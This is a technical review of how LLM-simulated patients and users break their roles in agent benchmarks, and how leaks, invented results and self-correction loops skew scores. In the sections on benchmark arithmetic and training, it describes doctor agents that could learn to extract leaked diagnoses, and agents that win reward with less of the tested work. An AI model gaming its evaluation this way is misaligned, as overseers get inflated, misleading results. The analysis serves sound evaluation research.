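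G-AMIE still missed more than a third of the red flags, but Vedadi and colleagues argue that even a very good clinician wouldn't ask about most of them. The exam designers had listed everything that might be worth asking and set no minimum. A checklist like this is useful for comparing two doctors on the same case, but it can't show that either skipped a required step. To show that, it would have to separate required questions, such as asking about allergies before a contrast scan, from optional ones.

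## Ways to keep agents in role

The simplest way to keep a patient agent in its role is to give it written instructions about what it must not do. More elaborate methods limit what the agent knows, limit what it can use in each reply, or check each reply before the doctor sees it.

### Written prohibitions

In *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System*, the virtual patient's prompt contains its whole case sheet and a list of rules. The patient must answer only what the doctor asks, give "one small piece of information at a time", use everyday words and stop after two short sentences. The rules make each request to the model slightly longer but require no extra model calls.

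Such rules sometimes fail in *DischargeBench*, the test of hospital discharge conversations. Llama 3.3 70B plays the patient and is told never to break character or reveal that it is an AI. The developers later searched the 11,911 conversations that had ended normally and found phrases such as "as an AI" in 358 (3 per cent). Some may be false alarms, because the search also looked for "I'm an assistant", which a patient could say about their job.

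The rules in a long list can also contradict each other. One rule in *DischargeBench* forbids the patient to volunteer information, but the description of a patient with a good memory allows specific details "unprompted when directly relevant". If the bus driver had this persona and brought up his testosterone unasked, he could be following one line of his prompt and breaking another. A designer has to read the finished prompt for each persona to find such conflicts, because each part looks sensible on its own.

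### Withholding the information

Telling a patient agent not to reveal its diagnosis leaves the diagnosis in the prompt, where the agent can repeat it. Omitting the diagnosis from the prompt prevents this, though the agent may still infer it from the symptoms.

CP-Env keeps test results from the patient too. Zhu and colleagues give a sample consultation with a 72-year-old who has had a lump on the scalp since birth. The patient reveals no test results, but calls the lump an "exophytic nodule" with a "normochromic" surface. The cases come from medical journals, and the patient's facts apparently keep the journals' wording. Withholding the diagnosis doesn't change that wording, so someone also has to rewrite the facts in words a patient would use.

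When the doctor asks the same patient for the reports of four scans, the patient denies having had any of them, although the record lists all four as completed. A real patient might not know what a scan showed but would remember having it. The program therefore needs to tell the patient agent what has happened to it during the visit, but not the results.

*OpenHospital* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives its simulated patients only what a person could feel or remember. During the conversation, the program retrieves memories from a searchable store of the patient's history, while the diagnosis and test reports stay hidden. The patients also have written instructions to disclose facts only in answer to targeted questions. GPT-5.2, which had the complete records, gave the replies average scores of 4.36 out of 5 for accuracy, 4.74 for relevance and 4.12 for fit with the persona. Liu and colleagues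 conclude that the patients did not break character, but these averages can't show that, because they don't count leaks and there was no comparison with a patient that had the full record.

Chen and colleagues did make that comparison for ClinVerse, using the improper questions described earlier. The table shows the effects of the split patient and the self-check, alone and together.

| Design | Replies with a suspected disclosure | The same, for requests for test results | Refusals |
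|---|---|---|---|
| One patient with the full record | 47.2% | 87.0% | 10.0% |
| Split patient | 36.8% | 66.0% | 19.7% |
| One patient with a self-check | 25.5% | 67.0% | 62.8% |
| Split patient with a self-check | 5.7% | 13.5% | 84.7% |

The split patient without a self-check had no test results to reveal, yet two thirds of its replies to requests for results seemed to contain some. Even allowing for false alarms in the word search, many of these results must have been made up. Withholding a fact from the patient can therefore cause it to invent one, which may mislead the doctor more than a leak would. The patient also needs instructions for what to say when it doesn't have an answer.

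The two measures worked better together than their separate effects would predict. The split alone left 78 per cent of the disclosures and the self-check alone left 54 per cent, so independent effects would have given

47.2 × 0.78 × 0.54 ≈ 19.9 per cent,

compared with the observed 5.7. One possible reason is that checking is easier when the patient's file contains only what the patient may say. Any test result in a reply is then clearly out of bounds. If the file also contains the results, a leaked result matches the record and may look like a correct answer. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation.

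ClinVerse also has a controller, a program that passes messages between the agents. It sends questions to the patient agent and test orders to the laboratory, and it keeps a hidden log of the information revealed. The doctor agent must state its actions in a fixed format, and each case record must be divided into information a patient could report and information only the hospital has. An automatic pipeline divided the records for 150,000 cases, too many for people to check one by one.

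The simulated laboratory can also leak information about the diagnosis. When a record lacks a requested result, ClinVerse uses a small model called ClinLab to predict one. Chen and colleagues found that the share of diagnoses in the right broad category rose from 35.6 to 39.2 per cent when they returned a blank instead. They suggest that the blank was a clue, although accuracy on the narrower diagnosis hardly changed. ClinLab removes that clue, but its predictions may also hint at the diagnosis because its training records included the patients' diagnoses.

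### Choosing the facts before speaking

Information boundaries don't stop the bus driver from reciting everything he is allowed to know. Fact selection limits what he can use in a single reply. In *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough*, it works like this:

1. Before any consultation, GPT-5-mini splits the case record into single facts, such as "left calf swollen" and "ten-hour flight last week".
2. When the doctor asks a question, the patient agent picks the most relevant facts, up to a maximum of two.
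3. The agent writes a reply based on those facts. If none is relevant, it says that it is unsure.

This is simpler than the State-Aware Patient Simulator, which first classifies the question and has a separate rule for each class. It also makes coverage easy to calculate, because the program has a list of the facts the agent picked for each reply. However, the agent might pick "left calf swollen" and then write "my legs are fine", or add a fact it didn't pick. The second error is more likely if the model can still see the whole record while it writes, because the selection is then only an instruction that the model may not follow.

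The limit of two facts per answer doesn't suit every question. "Are your legs swollen?" needs only one fact, so the agent could add a second by mentioning the flight. A patient who takes five medicines would need three answers to list them.

Limiting each answer to two facts also uses up turns. Consultations in *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough* last at most 16 turns, and its cases from hospital records contain an average of about 22 facts from the patient and 21 from examinations. A doctor needs at least 11 questions to get the whole history in an average case, which leaves at most five turns for tests and the diagnosis. Even a perfect interviewer may run out of turns before collecting every fact.

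The French OSCE researchers built a similar step without the limit. A model picks the relevant parts of the patient's sheet, and the model that writes the reply receives only those parts. The researchers added this step to a system that already corrected the patient's replies, then measured how much of the sheet appeared in the dialogue.

| Patient and doctor | Correction only | Correction and selection |
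|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, doctor with the full script | 54.3% | 56.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, doctor with half the script | 30.8% | 27.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini, doctor with the full script | 44.7% | 42.4% |

These figures don't clearly show whether selection helped. The researchers point out that a patient in an OSCE shouldn't disclose everything, so a higher share could mean better answers or more oversharing. A count of facts the doctor hadn't asked for would distinguish the two, but the researchers did not report one.

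Selection can also fail on short follow-up questions if the selector doesn't have the previous turns. For example, when the doctor asks, "And does it hurt?", "it" could mean the bus driver's calf or his chest.

### The French correction loop

Checking each reply before release can catch lapses that the rules and information boundaries don't prevent. In the French system, a controller checks the patient's reply against the patient's sheet and the conversation so far. It lists any errors and scores the reply from 0 to 10. If the score is below 8, a corrector receives the reply and the list of errors, with instructions to change as little as possible. The controller then scores the new version, and the loop can repeat up to three times.

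The controller sent 3.6 per cent of patient turns for correction, and correction raised the score in 79.5 per cent of those. But a higher score doesn't always mean the reply was repaired, since one that went from 3 to 6 would count as improved and still fail. The same controller gave both scores, so it would miss the same things each time.

The 3.6 per cent also covers both serious and trivial errors. A single asterisk or a bracketed gesture such as "(sighs)" limits the score to 4, which triggers a correction just as a false allergy would. The researchers don't say how many corrections were of each kind.

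The controller looks for contradictions, inventions, medical reasoning, long replies and descriptions of gestures, but its instructions have no explicit rule against volunteering facts. If the bus driver mentioned his testosterone too early, in one short and natural sentence, the controller would probably pass the reply. The loop is therefore better suited to catching fabrication than premature disclosure. The controller also penalizes a patient for suggesting a diagnosis, although the patient's own prompt doesn't mention this.

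It is unclear how much the loop improved the patient overall. When the doctor had the full script, Claude Haiku 4.5's replies averaged 4.97 out of 5 for relevance without the loop and 4.83 with it. When the doctor had half or a quarter of the script, relevance was slightly higher with the loop. The scores were already so close to the maximum without the loop that there was little room for a large benefit to show.

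Each patient reply takes one model call without these additions and three with selection and checking. A reply that keeps failing takes nine if every round consists of a correction and a new check. The researchers estimate the cost at about $0.20 per dialogue, which is affordable for a benchmark, but the extra calls make a student wait longer for each answer.

### An orchestrator that can delete a turn

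In *DischargeBench*, a model called the orchestrator judges each turn and can also step in. Its verdict determines what happens to a patient's message.

| Verdict on the patient's message | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Pass | Adds the message to the conversation |
| Warning, or a minor or moderate failure | Adds the message, and puts a correction in the patient's instructions for the next reply only |
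| Severe failure | Deletes the message and asks the patient for another, with a correction in its instructions |
| Severe failure again after two retries | Ends the conversation |

The mildest correction works well for problems of manner. If a distrustful patient has become too friendly, it can be more suspicious in its next reply. This correction doesn't work for leaks, because the faulty message stays in the conversation. If the bus driver says "embolism" and the orchestrator rates this as a moderate failure, the doctor will still have read the word. An orchestrator meant to prevent leaks should therefore treat every leak as severe.

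The program also checks and logs messages from the educator, the model under test, but never changes them. That makes sense for a benchmark, since a corrected educator would get credit for the orchestrator's work. Corrections should count toward the score when the supervisor is part of the product, as in g-AMIE, whose screening agent removes forbidden advice before a patient sees it.

The orchestrator runs on Qwen3.5 9B, a much smaller model than the 70-billion-parameter model that plays the patient. A full simulation for one educator took about three hours on five A100 processors, with every model running locally.

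Of 12,800 conversations, the orchestrator stopped 6.3 per cent because the patient kept breaking its persona, and another 0.6 per cent reached the limit of 100 turns. Conversations with difficult personas failed more often, at 16.9 per cent for distrustful patients and 10.0 per cent for anxious ones, compared with 2.2 per cent for neutral patients.

*DischargeBench* is only partly right to attribute the early stops to the simulated patient and not to the educator. The same patient model talked to all eight educators, but the failure rate ranged from about 4 per cent with MedGemma 27B to 13 per cent with MedGemma 4B. A weak educator may cause the patient to leave its role, for example by repeating itself.

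Some of the stopped patients may have been following their instructions. The anxious patient is supposed to repeat its fearful questions even after reassurance, but the orchestrator's list of failures includes repetition. The distrustful patient has to create friction and refuse questions that feel intrusive, which could look like derailing the conversation. The orchestrator is given these descriptions and could allow for them, but nobody reports having read the stopped conversations to check whether it did.

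It also passed as complete all 358 conversations in which an agent apparently admitted to being an AI. GPT-5.5, the best educator, had the most of these, with 116. A phrase search found them afterwards, and running the same search during the conversation would take almost no extra compute.

### Learning from earlier dialogues

With all these methods, the patient agent is just as likely to make the same mistake in the next consultation. *EvoPatient* (2024) aims to improve the agent through practice. A patient agent and several doctor agents hold simulated consultations, and the system saves experience from these to guide later questions and answers. After practising on 200 cases for about ten hours, its patients met the requirements of their role more than 10 per cent better than patients using other reasoning methods. But if the saved experience contains a lapse, the agents may copy it in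 later replies.

Doctor agents can learn from past consultations too. In OpenHospital, they compare their work with the correct answer after each case and save what they learn. Over 22 batches of training cases, the share of their test orders that were appropriate rose from 45 to 61 per cent, and diagnostic accuracy rose from 48 to 57 per cent.

Training that improves an agent's diagnoses may not improve its role adherence. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in ClinVerse, using the benchmark's scores as the reward. The share of cases in which the model named the right narrow diagnosis rose from 7.8 to 16.6 per cent, but the share of patient information it collected fell from 14.3 to 6.7 per cent. The trained model relied more on tests, even though the reward included points for taking a history. If its role had required a full history, training would have made its adherence worse.

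A simulated patient that reveals information it should withhold can do more harm in training than in a test. Such leaks raise the doctor's score in a test, but in training they may teach the doctor to seek them out, for example by asking to see the complete record.

One precaution is to filter the dialogues before training on them. *Doctor-R1* (2025), which trains a doctor agent in simulated consultations, draws on a store of high-quality past ones. What counts as high quality matters a great deal. Suppose the patient names the diagnosis in 2 per cent of dialogues, and the doctor is always right in those and right half the time otherwise. If a developer keeps only dialogues with a correct diagnosis, the share with leaks becomes

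0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.5) ≈ 0.039,

which is nearly double. A filter based on success therefore favours leaks unless a separate check for role adherence removes them.

Filtering also reduces the amount of data. *DischargeBench* found that 11,049 of its 12,800 conversations (86 per cent) would remain after dropping unfinished ones, those in which an agent appeared to admit being an AI, and short ones that covered less than half the required topics. This was only an audit, and the published scores include the faulty conversations.

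### What correction can hide

A corrected transcript doesn't show how often the patient originally broke its role. The rate of corrections doesn't show this either, because a checker, like any LLM judge, misses some lapses and flags some good replies.

The French controller flagged 3.6 per cent of replies. Suppose, for illustration, that it caught 70 per cent of lapses and never raised a false alarm. About 5 per cent of the original replies (0.036 / 0.7 ≈ 0.051) would then have contained a lapse. Even if every reply whose score improved was fully repaired, 2.3 per cent of the released replies would still contain a lapse. In a consultation with 15 independent replies, the chance of at least one remaining lapse would be about 29 per cent.

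To estimate s and w, an auditor needs the original replies as well as the corrected ones. *DischargeBench* logs every verdict, correction and deleted message, which makes such an audit possible. If a benchmark saves only the final transcript, nobody can distinguish a simulated patient that follows its role from one that needs constant correction.

Discarding failed conversations can bias the sample. Distrustful patients made up a fifth of the conversations in *DischargeBench*, but dropping every failed conversation would reduce their share to about 18 per cent. GPT-5.5's patients scored 0.53 on understanding their care when they were distrustful and 0.72 on average, so this would raise its average by about 0.005. The bias could be larger if the remaining distrustful patients were those that had shown the least distrust. *DischargeBench* avoided this problem by scoring the stopped conversations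 too, but an educator can then lose marks because the patient broke its role and the conversation ended early.

A checker may also make the same mistakes as the simulated patient. The French OSCE researchers apparently used the same model to write, check and correct the replies in each set-up. If that model treats "palpitations" as an everyday word, it may use the word as the patient and approve it as the controller. As with judges, using a checker from another model family should help, although models trained on similar text can still make the same mistake.

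People therefore need to read some of the replies the checker passed, as well as those it flagged. If they read 300 passed replies chosen at random and find no lapses, the lapse rate among all passed replies is probably below 1 per cent.

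## How role failures change benchmark results

If the bus driver tells the doctor agent that he has a clot in his lung, the doctor's score includes a diagnosis it didn't work out. The ranking of doctors can also change if some get him to say it more often than others. A doctor that already has the answer may skip the questions and tests that the benchmark was meant to measure. A model trained on these consultations may learn to ask patients for their diagnosis.

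These effects can come apart. Some lapses hardly change the scores but change a lot about how the agent earned them.

### The arithmetic of a leak

Let a be a doctor's accuracy when the patient keeps to its role, b its accuracy after a leak, and L the share of consultations with a leak. The benchmark will then report

observed accuracy = (1 − L)a + Lb = a + L(b − a).

Take two invented doctors that both score 95 per cent after a leak. Doctor A scores 62 per cent unaided and triggers leaks in 2 per cent of cases. Doctor B scores 60 per cent unaided and triggers them in 20 per cent. Their observed scores are

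A: 0.98 × 0.62 + 0.02 × 0.95 ≈ 0.63

B: 0.80 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.67.

The worse doctor now leads by about four points. B would overtake A once its leak rate passed 7.6 per cent.

Leaks can change the doctors' order only if the patient leaks more often to one doctor than to the other. If the leak rate were 20 per cent for both, A would score 68.6 per cent and B 67. Both scores would be too high, and the gap would shrink from 2 points to 1.6, so it would take more cases to tell the doctors apart.

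Simulated patients might leak the diagnosis to some doctors more often than to others, because some doctors ask riskier questions, such as "Has anyone told you what this is?", and some talk for longer. In ClinDEF, GPT-4.1-mini took 8.3 turns on average and DeepSeek-R1 took 3.9. If a patient leaked in 5 per cent of turns, GPT-4.1-mini would get a leak in about 35 per cent of its consultations and DeepSeek-R1 in about 18 per cent. If a patient leaked in 0.5 per cent of turns, they would get leaks in about 4 and 2 per cent, a difference that could matter only between doctors that were nearly tied.

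The formula also assumes that leaks fall on cases at random. Suppose instead that doctor B asks its improper question only when it is stuck, on cases it would otherwise get right 30 per cent of the time. The leaks then add 0.20 × (0.95 − 0.30), or 13 points, and B scores 73 per cent. Dropping the consultations with leaks would not fix this, because the ones left are B's easier cases, on which its accuracy is

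(0.60 − 0.20 × 0.30) / 0.80 = 0.675.

B would still appear to beat A. A fairer remedy is to run the same cases again with a patient that doesn't leak.

In ClinDEF, leaked diagnoses probably made little difference to the doctors' accuracy scores, unless one doctor received far more of them than the others. The clinicians' audit is consistent with a rate of named diagnoses as high as about 3.6 per cent. Even if every leak at that rate led to a correct answer, leaks would add about 1 point to the most accurate doctor's score and 2 points to the least accurate doctor's. The standard errors in Tang and colleagues' accuracy table are about as large, at 1 to 3 points.

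### Patients that make a doctor look worse

When b is lower than a, the same formula gives a score that is too low. This happened when the patients in MedDialBench invented symptoms.

A simulated patient can also change benchmark results by overplaying its part. In *The Average Patient* (2026), a study of simulated psychiatric patients, an AI interviewer rated depression on the PHQ-9, a nine-item questionnaire whose total places a person in a severity band. When the patients worked from a real person's profile of symptoms, the interviewer put 42 to 61 per cent of them in the right band, depending on the model that played the patient. When the role stated only a severity, it put 20 to 26 per cent in the right band. It rated nearly all the patients labelled mild to moderately severe as worse than their label, so only the severe ones were rated correctly. The study concludes that scoring an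 interviewer against a stated severity halves its measured accuracy.

It is debatable whether these patients broke their role. A label such as "mildly depressed" doesn't specify which symptoms the person has or how often, and a model may treat it as a diagnosis and act out the full condition. The fault may then lie with whoever wrote the role. Either way, a benchmark that scored the interviewer against the label would count the mismatch as the interviewer's error.

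Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. If a simulated patient reveals too much in some cases and misleads in others, the average score could be the same as with a patient that kept to its role.

### One agent, seven simulated customers

The most detailed measurement of how much the simulator matters comes from customer service. For UserProxyBench, Jain and Sandhu kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer, testing seven models on the same 375 tasks. The agent got a reward of 1 for completing a task and 0 otherwise, so its average reward is the share of tasks it completed.

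| Type of task | Tasks | Lowest average reward | Highest | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 114 | 83.3% | 96.5% | 13.2 |
| Airline | 50 | 64.0% | 92.0% | 28.0 |
| Retail | 114 | 58.8% | 88.6% | 29.8 |
| Banking | 97 | 41.2% | 45.8% | 4.6 |
| Average of the four | 375 | 64.4% | 79.6% | 15.2 |

A reader who saw only the bottom row might take 64.4 and 79.6 per cent for the scores of two different agents.

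Some of the 15.2-point range is due to chance, because each customer went through each task only once. Even if the seven customers had been equally good and had each been given a fresh set of tasks, their averages would typically have spread over about 6 points. Without GPT-5.4-mini, the lowest average is 72.0 per cent and the range halves to 7.6 points, which isn't far above what chance could produce.

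Broken rules explain only part of the difference. The agent earned its lowest reward with GPT-5.4-mini as the customer, and that model also had the lowest User Fidelity Score (the share of episodes with no broken rule). But Qwen3.6-35B kept every rule in only 61 per cent of episodes, and the agent did nearly as well with it as with the most faithful customer. The correlation between fidelity and reward is about 0.5 across the seven models, but roughly zero without GPT-5.4-mini. Two customers can both follow their instructions and still differ in how clearly they explain what they want.

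The effect of a lapse also depends on its type. Jain and Sandhu compared the agent's success rate with and without each type of failure, holding the customer model and the type of task constant. Goal deviation, such as giving up early, occurred in 134 episodes and lowered the success rate by 51.5 points on average. Premature disclosure occurred in 480 episodes and lowered it by 4.3 points on average, though in the median comparison the success rate was 3.3 points higher with premature disclosure than without it.

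An agent can therefore score well even when the simulated customer breaks its rules. The customer broke at least one rule in 24.4 per cent of the episodes that the agent completed successfully. In telecom, the agent had the same success rate, 94.7 per cent, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1-mini as the customer, although one kept all its rules in 47 per cent of episodes and the other in 74 per cent. Most of the violations in successful episodes were probably too minor to decide the outcome, since premature disclosure had little effect on the success rate.

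*ARGUS* (2026), a framework for building simulated users, found the same problem in retail and booking tasks. It measured how often a dialogue counted as a success even though the simulated user had made an error. With the weakest combination of method and model, this false positive rate was 64.7 per cent. In some of these dialogues, the simulated user had taken a shortcut that led the agent to the correct final state.

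UserProxyBench has two main weaknesses. It ran each task only once, so the 15.2 points are uncertain. Claude Opus 4.8 also both wrote the criteria and graded the customers. This doesn't affect the agent's reward, but it could distort the 24.4 per cent and the comparison between types of failure. The human check was small, with one author reading ten tasks from start to finish and reviewing 50 more criteria and judgements.

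The medical counterpart is PULSE-CARE, an audit of clinical agent tests with simulated patients by Dutta, Mishra and colleagues (2026). *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* cites the audit as showing that agents' scores change substantially when another model plays the patient, so a score holds only for the simulator used to obtain it.

### The same success with less work

Among successful episodes, Jain and Sandhu found that the agent made 1.06 fewer tool calls, such as looking up an account, and asked 0.26 fewer questions when the customer had disclosed too much. This held for all seven customer models. The agent received the same reward for doing less of the work the task was designed to test.

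The agent took more turns with customers that had higher fidelity. Across the seven customers, its average number of turns correlated at 0.955 with fidelity and 0.594 with reward. Seven points are few for a correlation, but the pattern makes sense, because an agent has to ask more questions when the customer doesn't volunteer information.

Premature disclosure can therefore distort measures of efficiency more than accuracy. ClinDEF measures how many turns a doctor takes and what share of its findings are positive. If the doctor asks the bus driver about his legs and he mentions both the swollen calf and the testosterone, the doctor gets two positive findings from one question. It may then appear to be an expert interviewer only because the patient volunteered information.

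*KlinikeBench* guards against this by giving no credit for volunteered facts. Each case has a list of topics, typically four, that the doctor must explicitly ask about. To pass, the doctor must also name the right disease, use every required tool, such as a test order or a referral, and respect limits on how it uses them. The best model, Claude Opus 5, named the right disease in 90.7 per cent of cases but passed only 29.4 per cent. On average it covered 89.9 per cent of the required topics, but it completed all the required tool use in 44.1 per cent of cases, so most of the gap comes from missing actions.

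If the bus driver volunteers that contrast dye gave him hives, a sensible doctor has less reason to ask about allergies, but under this rule a doctor that doesn't ask loses the mark and fails the case. The patient's lapse can therefore raise the doctor's diagnostic accuracy and lower its pass rate. An examiner could avoid this by marking the topic as not assessable when the patient brings it up first.

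### Results that hardly moved

Other benchmarks changed much less when their designers swapped the simulator. Tang and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 take turns as ClinDEF's patient and examiner, with the same cases and the same 15 doctors. They then compared the three rankings by accuracy, using Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)],

where d is the difference between a doctor's two ranks and n the number of doctors. The correlations were 0.946 between GPT-5 and Gemini, 0.954 between GPT-5 and Claude, and 0.964 between Gemini and Claude. The top four doctors stayed in the same order, and seven of the 15 had the same rank every time.

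These correlations are high, but one doctor's rank could still change considerably. With 15 doctors, a ρ of 0.946 means that the squared differences in rank add up to 30. This could happen if one doctor fell five places and the five doctors that overtook it each rose by one (25 + 5 = 30).

Agreement between simulators also can't reveal a fault they share. All three worked from case profiles that describe the disease, so they could all have given doctors the same kind of hint. The comparison ranked doctors by accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the number of turns or the completeness of the history was equally stable.

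KlinikeBench ran a similar test with eight doctor models, four patient models and 50 cases. The ranking of the doctor models stayed broadly the same, but the leader changed. GPT-6 Astra came first when GPT-5.4-mini played the patient, and Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 tied for first when Claude Haiku 4.5 did. This change could easily be chance, because a single case is worth 2 points and each change of patient model required new consultations.

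The third example comes from outside medicine. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that run errands in simulated versions of apps such as Amazon and Spotify. An agent told to return a shirt might find two recent orders and have to ask which one the user means. The simulated user first checks whether the agent's question matches one on a short list of questions and answers. If it does, the simulated user gives the listed answer in its own words. If not, it replies with something like "Please decide it yourself."

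In AppWorld-UL, with GPT-5.5 as the agent, the success rate on 516 tasks was 39.2 per cent when GPT-4.1 played the user, 44.5 per cent with GPT-5 and 41.8 per cent with GPT-5.5. The standard deviation of these three rates is 2.2 points, compared with 4.9 for UserProxyBench's seven averages, calculated the same way. Much of the variation in AppWorld-UL may be noise, since three runs of this size would typically differ by up to 4 points even with identical users. The researchers also read 312 of the simulated user's replies and judged only four to be wrong.

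Leaks would matter a great deal in AppWorld-UL if they happened. The agent completed 78.1 per cent of tasks when the researchers put all the user's answers in its instructions, and 12.8 per cent when the user refused to answer anything. By the leak formula, a user that gave all its answers at the start of one task in ten would add about 0.10 × (78.1 − 41.8), or 3.6 points, to the share of tasks completed. The score is stable because this user has little chance to leak. Most tasks have only one to three answers to find, and the user can't change the subject or decide that the task is finished.

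### When both findings hold

The studies that found large effects and those that found small ones mostly measured different things.

| Benchmark | Agents tested | Simulators compared | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| UserProxyBench | 1 | 7 | Average reward ranged over 15.2 points |
| AppWorld-UL | 1 | 3 | Success rate ranged over 5.3 points |
| ClinDEF | 15 | 3 | Rank correlations of 0.946 to 0.964 |
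| KlinikeBench | 8 | 4 | Similar order, different leader |

Write the score of doctor i with patient k as

y_ik = a_i + s_k + e_ik,

where a_i is the doctor's skill, s_k is an effect that patient k has on every doctor, and e_ik is an effect peculiar to that pairing. A talkative patient that helps every doctor by 10 points has a large s_k. All the scores rise and the ranking stays the same. Two doctors change places only if the difference between their e_ik values is larger than the difference in their skill.

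UserProxyBench had only one agent, so it can't separate s_k from e_ik. Its 15.2-point shift might be the same for every agent, in which case it wouldn't change a ranking. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which also varied the simulated users and kept GPT-4o as the only agent, acknowledges that its findings might differ for weaker or stronger agents. ClinDEF has the opposite gap, because its rank correlation would be the same if all 15 doctors' accuracies had risen by 10 points. Hindsight in case texts had a similar effect, raising agents' scores considerably but barely changing their order.

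The correlation also depends on how widely the doctors' abilities vary. ClinDEF's doctors ranged from 48 to 73 per cent. If a new patient model had moved each score up or down by about 2 points, independently of the others, the correlation would still have been around 0.95. But the doctors in third, fourth and fifth place were only 0.13 points apart, so changes of 2 points could have put them in any order. A benchmark can thus be reliable for telling a strong doctor from a weak one but useless for choosing between two good ones, which is often what leaderboard readers want to do.

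The choice of simulators also matters. ClinDEF compared three leading models, and AppWorld-UL used three from one company. UserProxyBench included small, cheap models, which developers often use because the simulated user has to run thousands of times. Benchmark results that are stable across three leading models may change with a cheap one.

Simulated patients are probably harder to keep consistent than AppWorld-UL's users. A case record can contain 20 or more facts, and a request such as "Tell me more" could match several of them. The model playing the patient therefore has more decisions to make, and two models may decide differently.

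To settle how role failures affect benchmark results, an experiment would need to pair several simulated doctors with several simulated patients, run every pairing more than once, and report the scores and leak rates for each pairing. KlinikeBench's test comes closest, but it has too few cases to separate a real effect from chance.

### What a model learns from a faulty patient

A doctor model trained with GRPO, a widely used method, could learn to seek out leaks. The model attempts the same case several times, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. On a hard case, these may be only the attempts in which the patient gave the answer away.

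Premature disclosure could be harmful even though it hardly changes the reward. In UserProxyBench, the agent earned full reward when it succeeded after asking less and looking up less. A doctor trained on such conversations may never learn to ask about over-the-counter medicines, because its patients always mention them. It would then do badly with a patient who waits to be asked. Jain and Sandhu didn't train anything, and they leave a comparison of agents trained with faithful and unfaithful users to future work.

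Training runs are also large enough to include many role failures. Jain and Sandhu estimate that simulating the user for 64 attempts at each of 1,000 tasks would cost about $1,100 with Gemma 31B and about $3,600 with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Gemma keeps all its rules in 84.5 per cent of episodes and Gemini in 86.4 per cent, so about 9,900 of the 64,000 conversations would include a broken rule with Gemma and about 8,700 with Gemini. Paying three times as much would prevent only about an eighth of these failures, so a developer would do better to screen the conversations as well.

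As with Doctor-R1's store of past consultations, screening removes only the faults it checks for. KlinikeBench trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 1,235 successful consultations by leading models. On 50 unseen cases, the small model's coverage of the required topics rose from 39.7 to 77.5 per cent and its diagnostic accuracy from 26 to 39 per cent. The scoring rule probably helped, because it would not have counted a consultation as a success if the patient had volunteered everything.

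They then continued training with GRPO, rewarding one copy of the model for the diagnosis alone and another for meeting all four requirements. The changes were too small to show whether either reward had helped. The trained model passed one case in which it covered all five required topics but later wrote incoherent sentences to the patient, which the scoring did not penalize.

Some evidence suggests that skills learned from simulated patients carry over to people. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* tested its trained agent on psychiatrists playing patients. Fifteen other psychiatrists, who graded the transcripts without knowing which agent had produced them, rated the trained agent's clinical skills above those of the model it started from. The psychiatrists who had played the patients also preferred it. The study didn't test how much better the agent might have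 been if trained with more faithful simulated patients.

*The Average Patient* gives a less encouraging result for a simpler task, screening people for depression. A model trained on simulated patients was less accurate than one trained on real respondents, and its probability estimates were less reliable. The researchers had matched the real respondents to the simulated patients on total score, so a difference in overall severity can't explain the gap.

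## Whether patients that keep their role resemble real people

A patient agent can follow every rule without resembling a real person. A real man in the bus driver's position might bring up his testosterone unasked, forget the scan that gave him hives, or say his breathlessness began on Tuesday and later say Thursday. Checks for role adherence, such as UserProxyBench's, aren't meant to detect this difference.

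The role specification may itself be unrealistic. If a case record describes someone with every textbook symptom and a perfect memory for dates, an agent that follows it will portray a patient few doctors ever meet.

### How accurately people play patients

Medical schools check whether human performers keep to their cases. *Accuracy of portrayal by standardized patients* (Baig, Beran and colleagues, 2014) studied four stations of a high-stakes OSCE. The exam had so many candidates that it ran on four parallel tracks, so the organisers trained four people for each case, 16 in all. Two physicians assessed each portrayal using a form based on the station's guidelines, and a third reviewed any item on which they disagreed. This method is close to an audit of a patient agent, and it also shows whether four people playing the same part behave alike.

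*Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region*, a review covering Germany, Austria and Switzerland, reports that people trained to play patients cannot be told apart from real patients and perform reliably when they repeat a case. This is weak evidence for a general claim, because the review relies on studies from 1990 and 1991 that it cites secondhand, through another paper.

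How convincing performers are as patients depends largely on preparation. *Strengthening the planning and design of Objective Structured Clinical Examinations* recommends assessing every performer after training and before the exam. Abdulwahab (2015), in the *Proceedings of the 9th Annual Dubai Medical Education Symposium 2015*, describes a Saudi medical school that hired students from other colleges and trained them on the day of the exam. In a survey of 125 medical students, between 50 and 60 per cent said the performers were not well trained. Even more said the performers looked wrong for their parts, since most of the patients they played were over 40.

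Educators also use rating scales such as the Maastricht Assessment of Simulated Patients (MaSP, 2004), which covers how authentic a performance is and how much it helps the learner. *Beyond Prompt* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) drew on it to rate simulated patients with impaired memory, attention or reasoning. The method shifts the model's internal activity towards the impairment as it writes randomly chosen words, and doing this for a larger share of words makes the impairment more severe. In conversations with an AI therapist, these patients averaged 3.96 out of 5 for authenticity, compared with 3.32 for GPT-5 with a plain prompt.

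When Zhang and colleagues applied the shift to every word, authenticity was slightly higher, at 4.04, but the patient was worse at showing the degree of illness its role called for. Raters' rankings of the dialogues by severity matched the intended order less well, with a score of 0.54 instead of 0.77. The raters were volunteers from the researchers' own group and academic circle, and they did not rate any human actors, so the scores can't be used to compare the simulation with a trained performer.

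### AIPatient and the human volunteers

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Simulated patient systems powered by large language model-based AI agents*, compared a simulated patient with people. Their system, AIPatient, looks up its answers in a database built from 1,500 hospital admissions, checks them and rewrites them to suit the patient's personality. Twenty medical students each took the histories of two patients twice, once with AIPatient playing the patient and once with a trained volunteer, through a text interface that hid which was which.

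| Students' average rating out of 5 | AIPatient | Volunteers | Significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the case script without contradictions | 4.32 | 4.08 | No |
| Answers matched the intended condition | 4.24 | 3.90 | No |
| Showed believable emotions | 4.37 | 3.74 | Yes |
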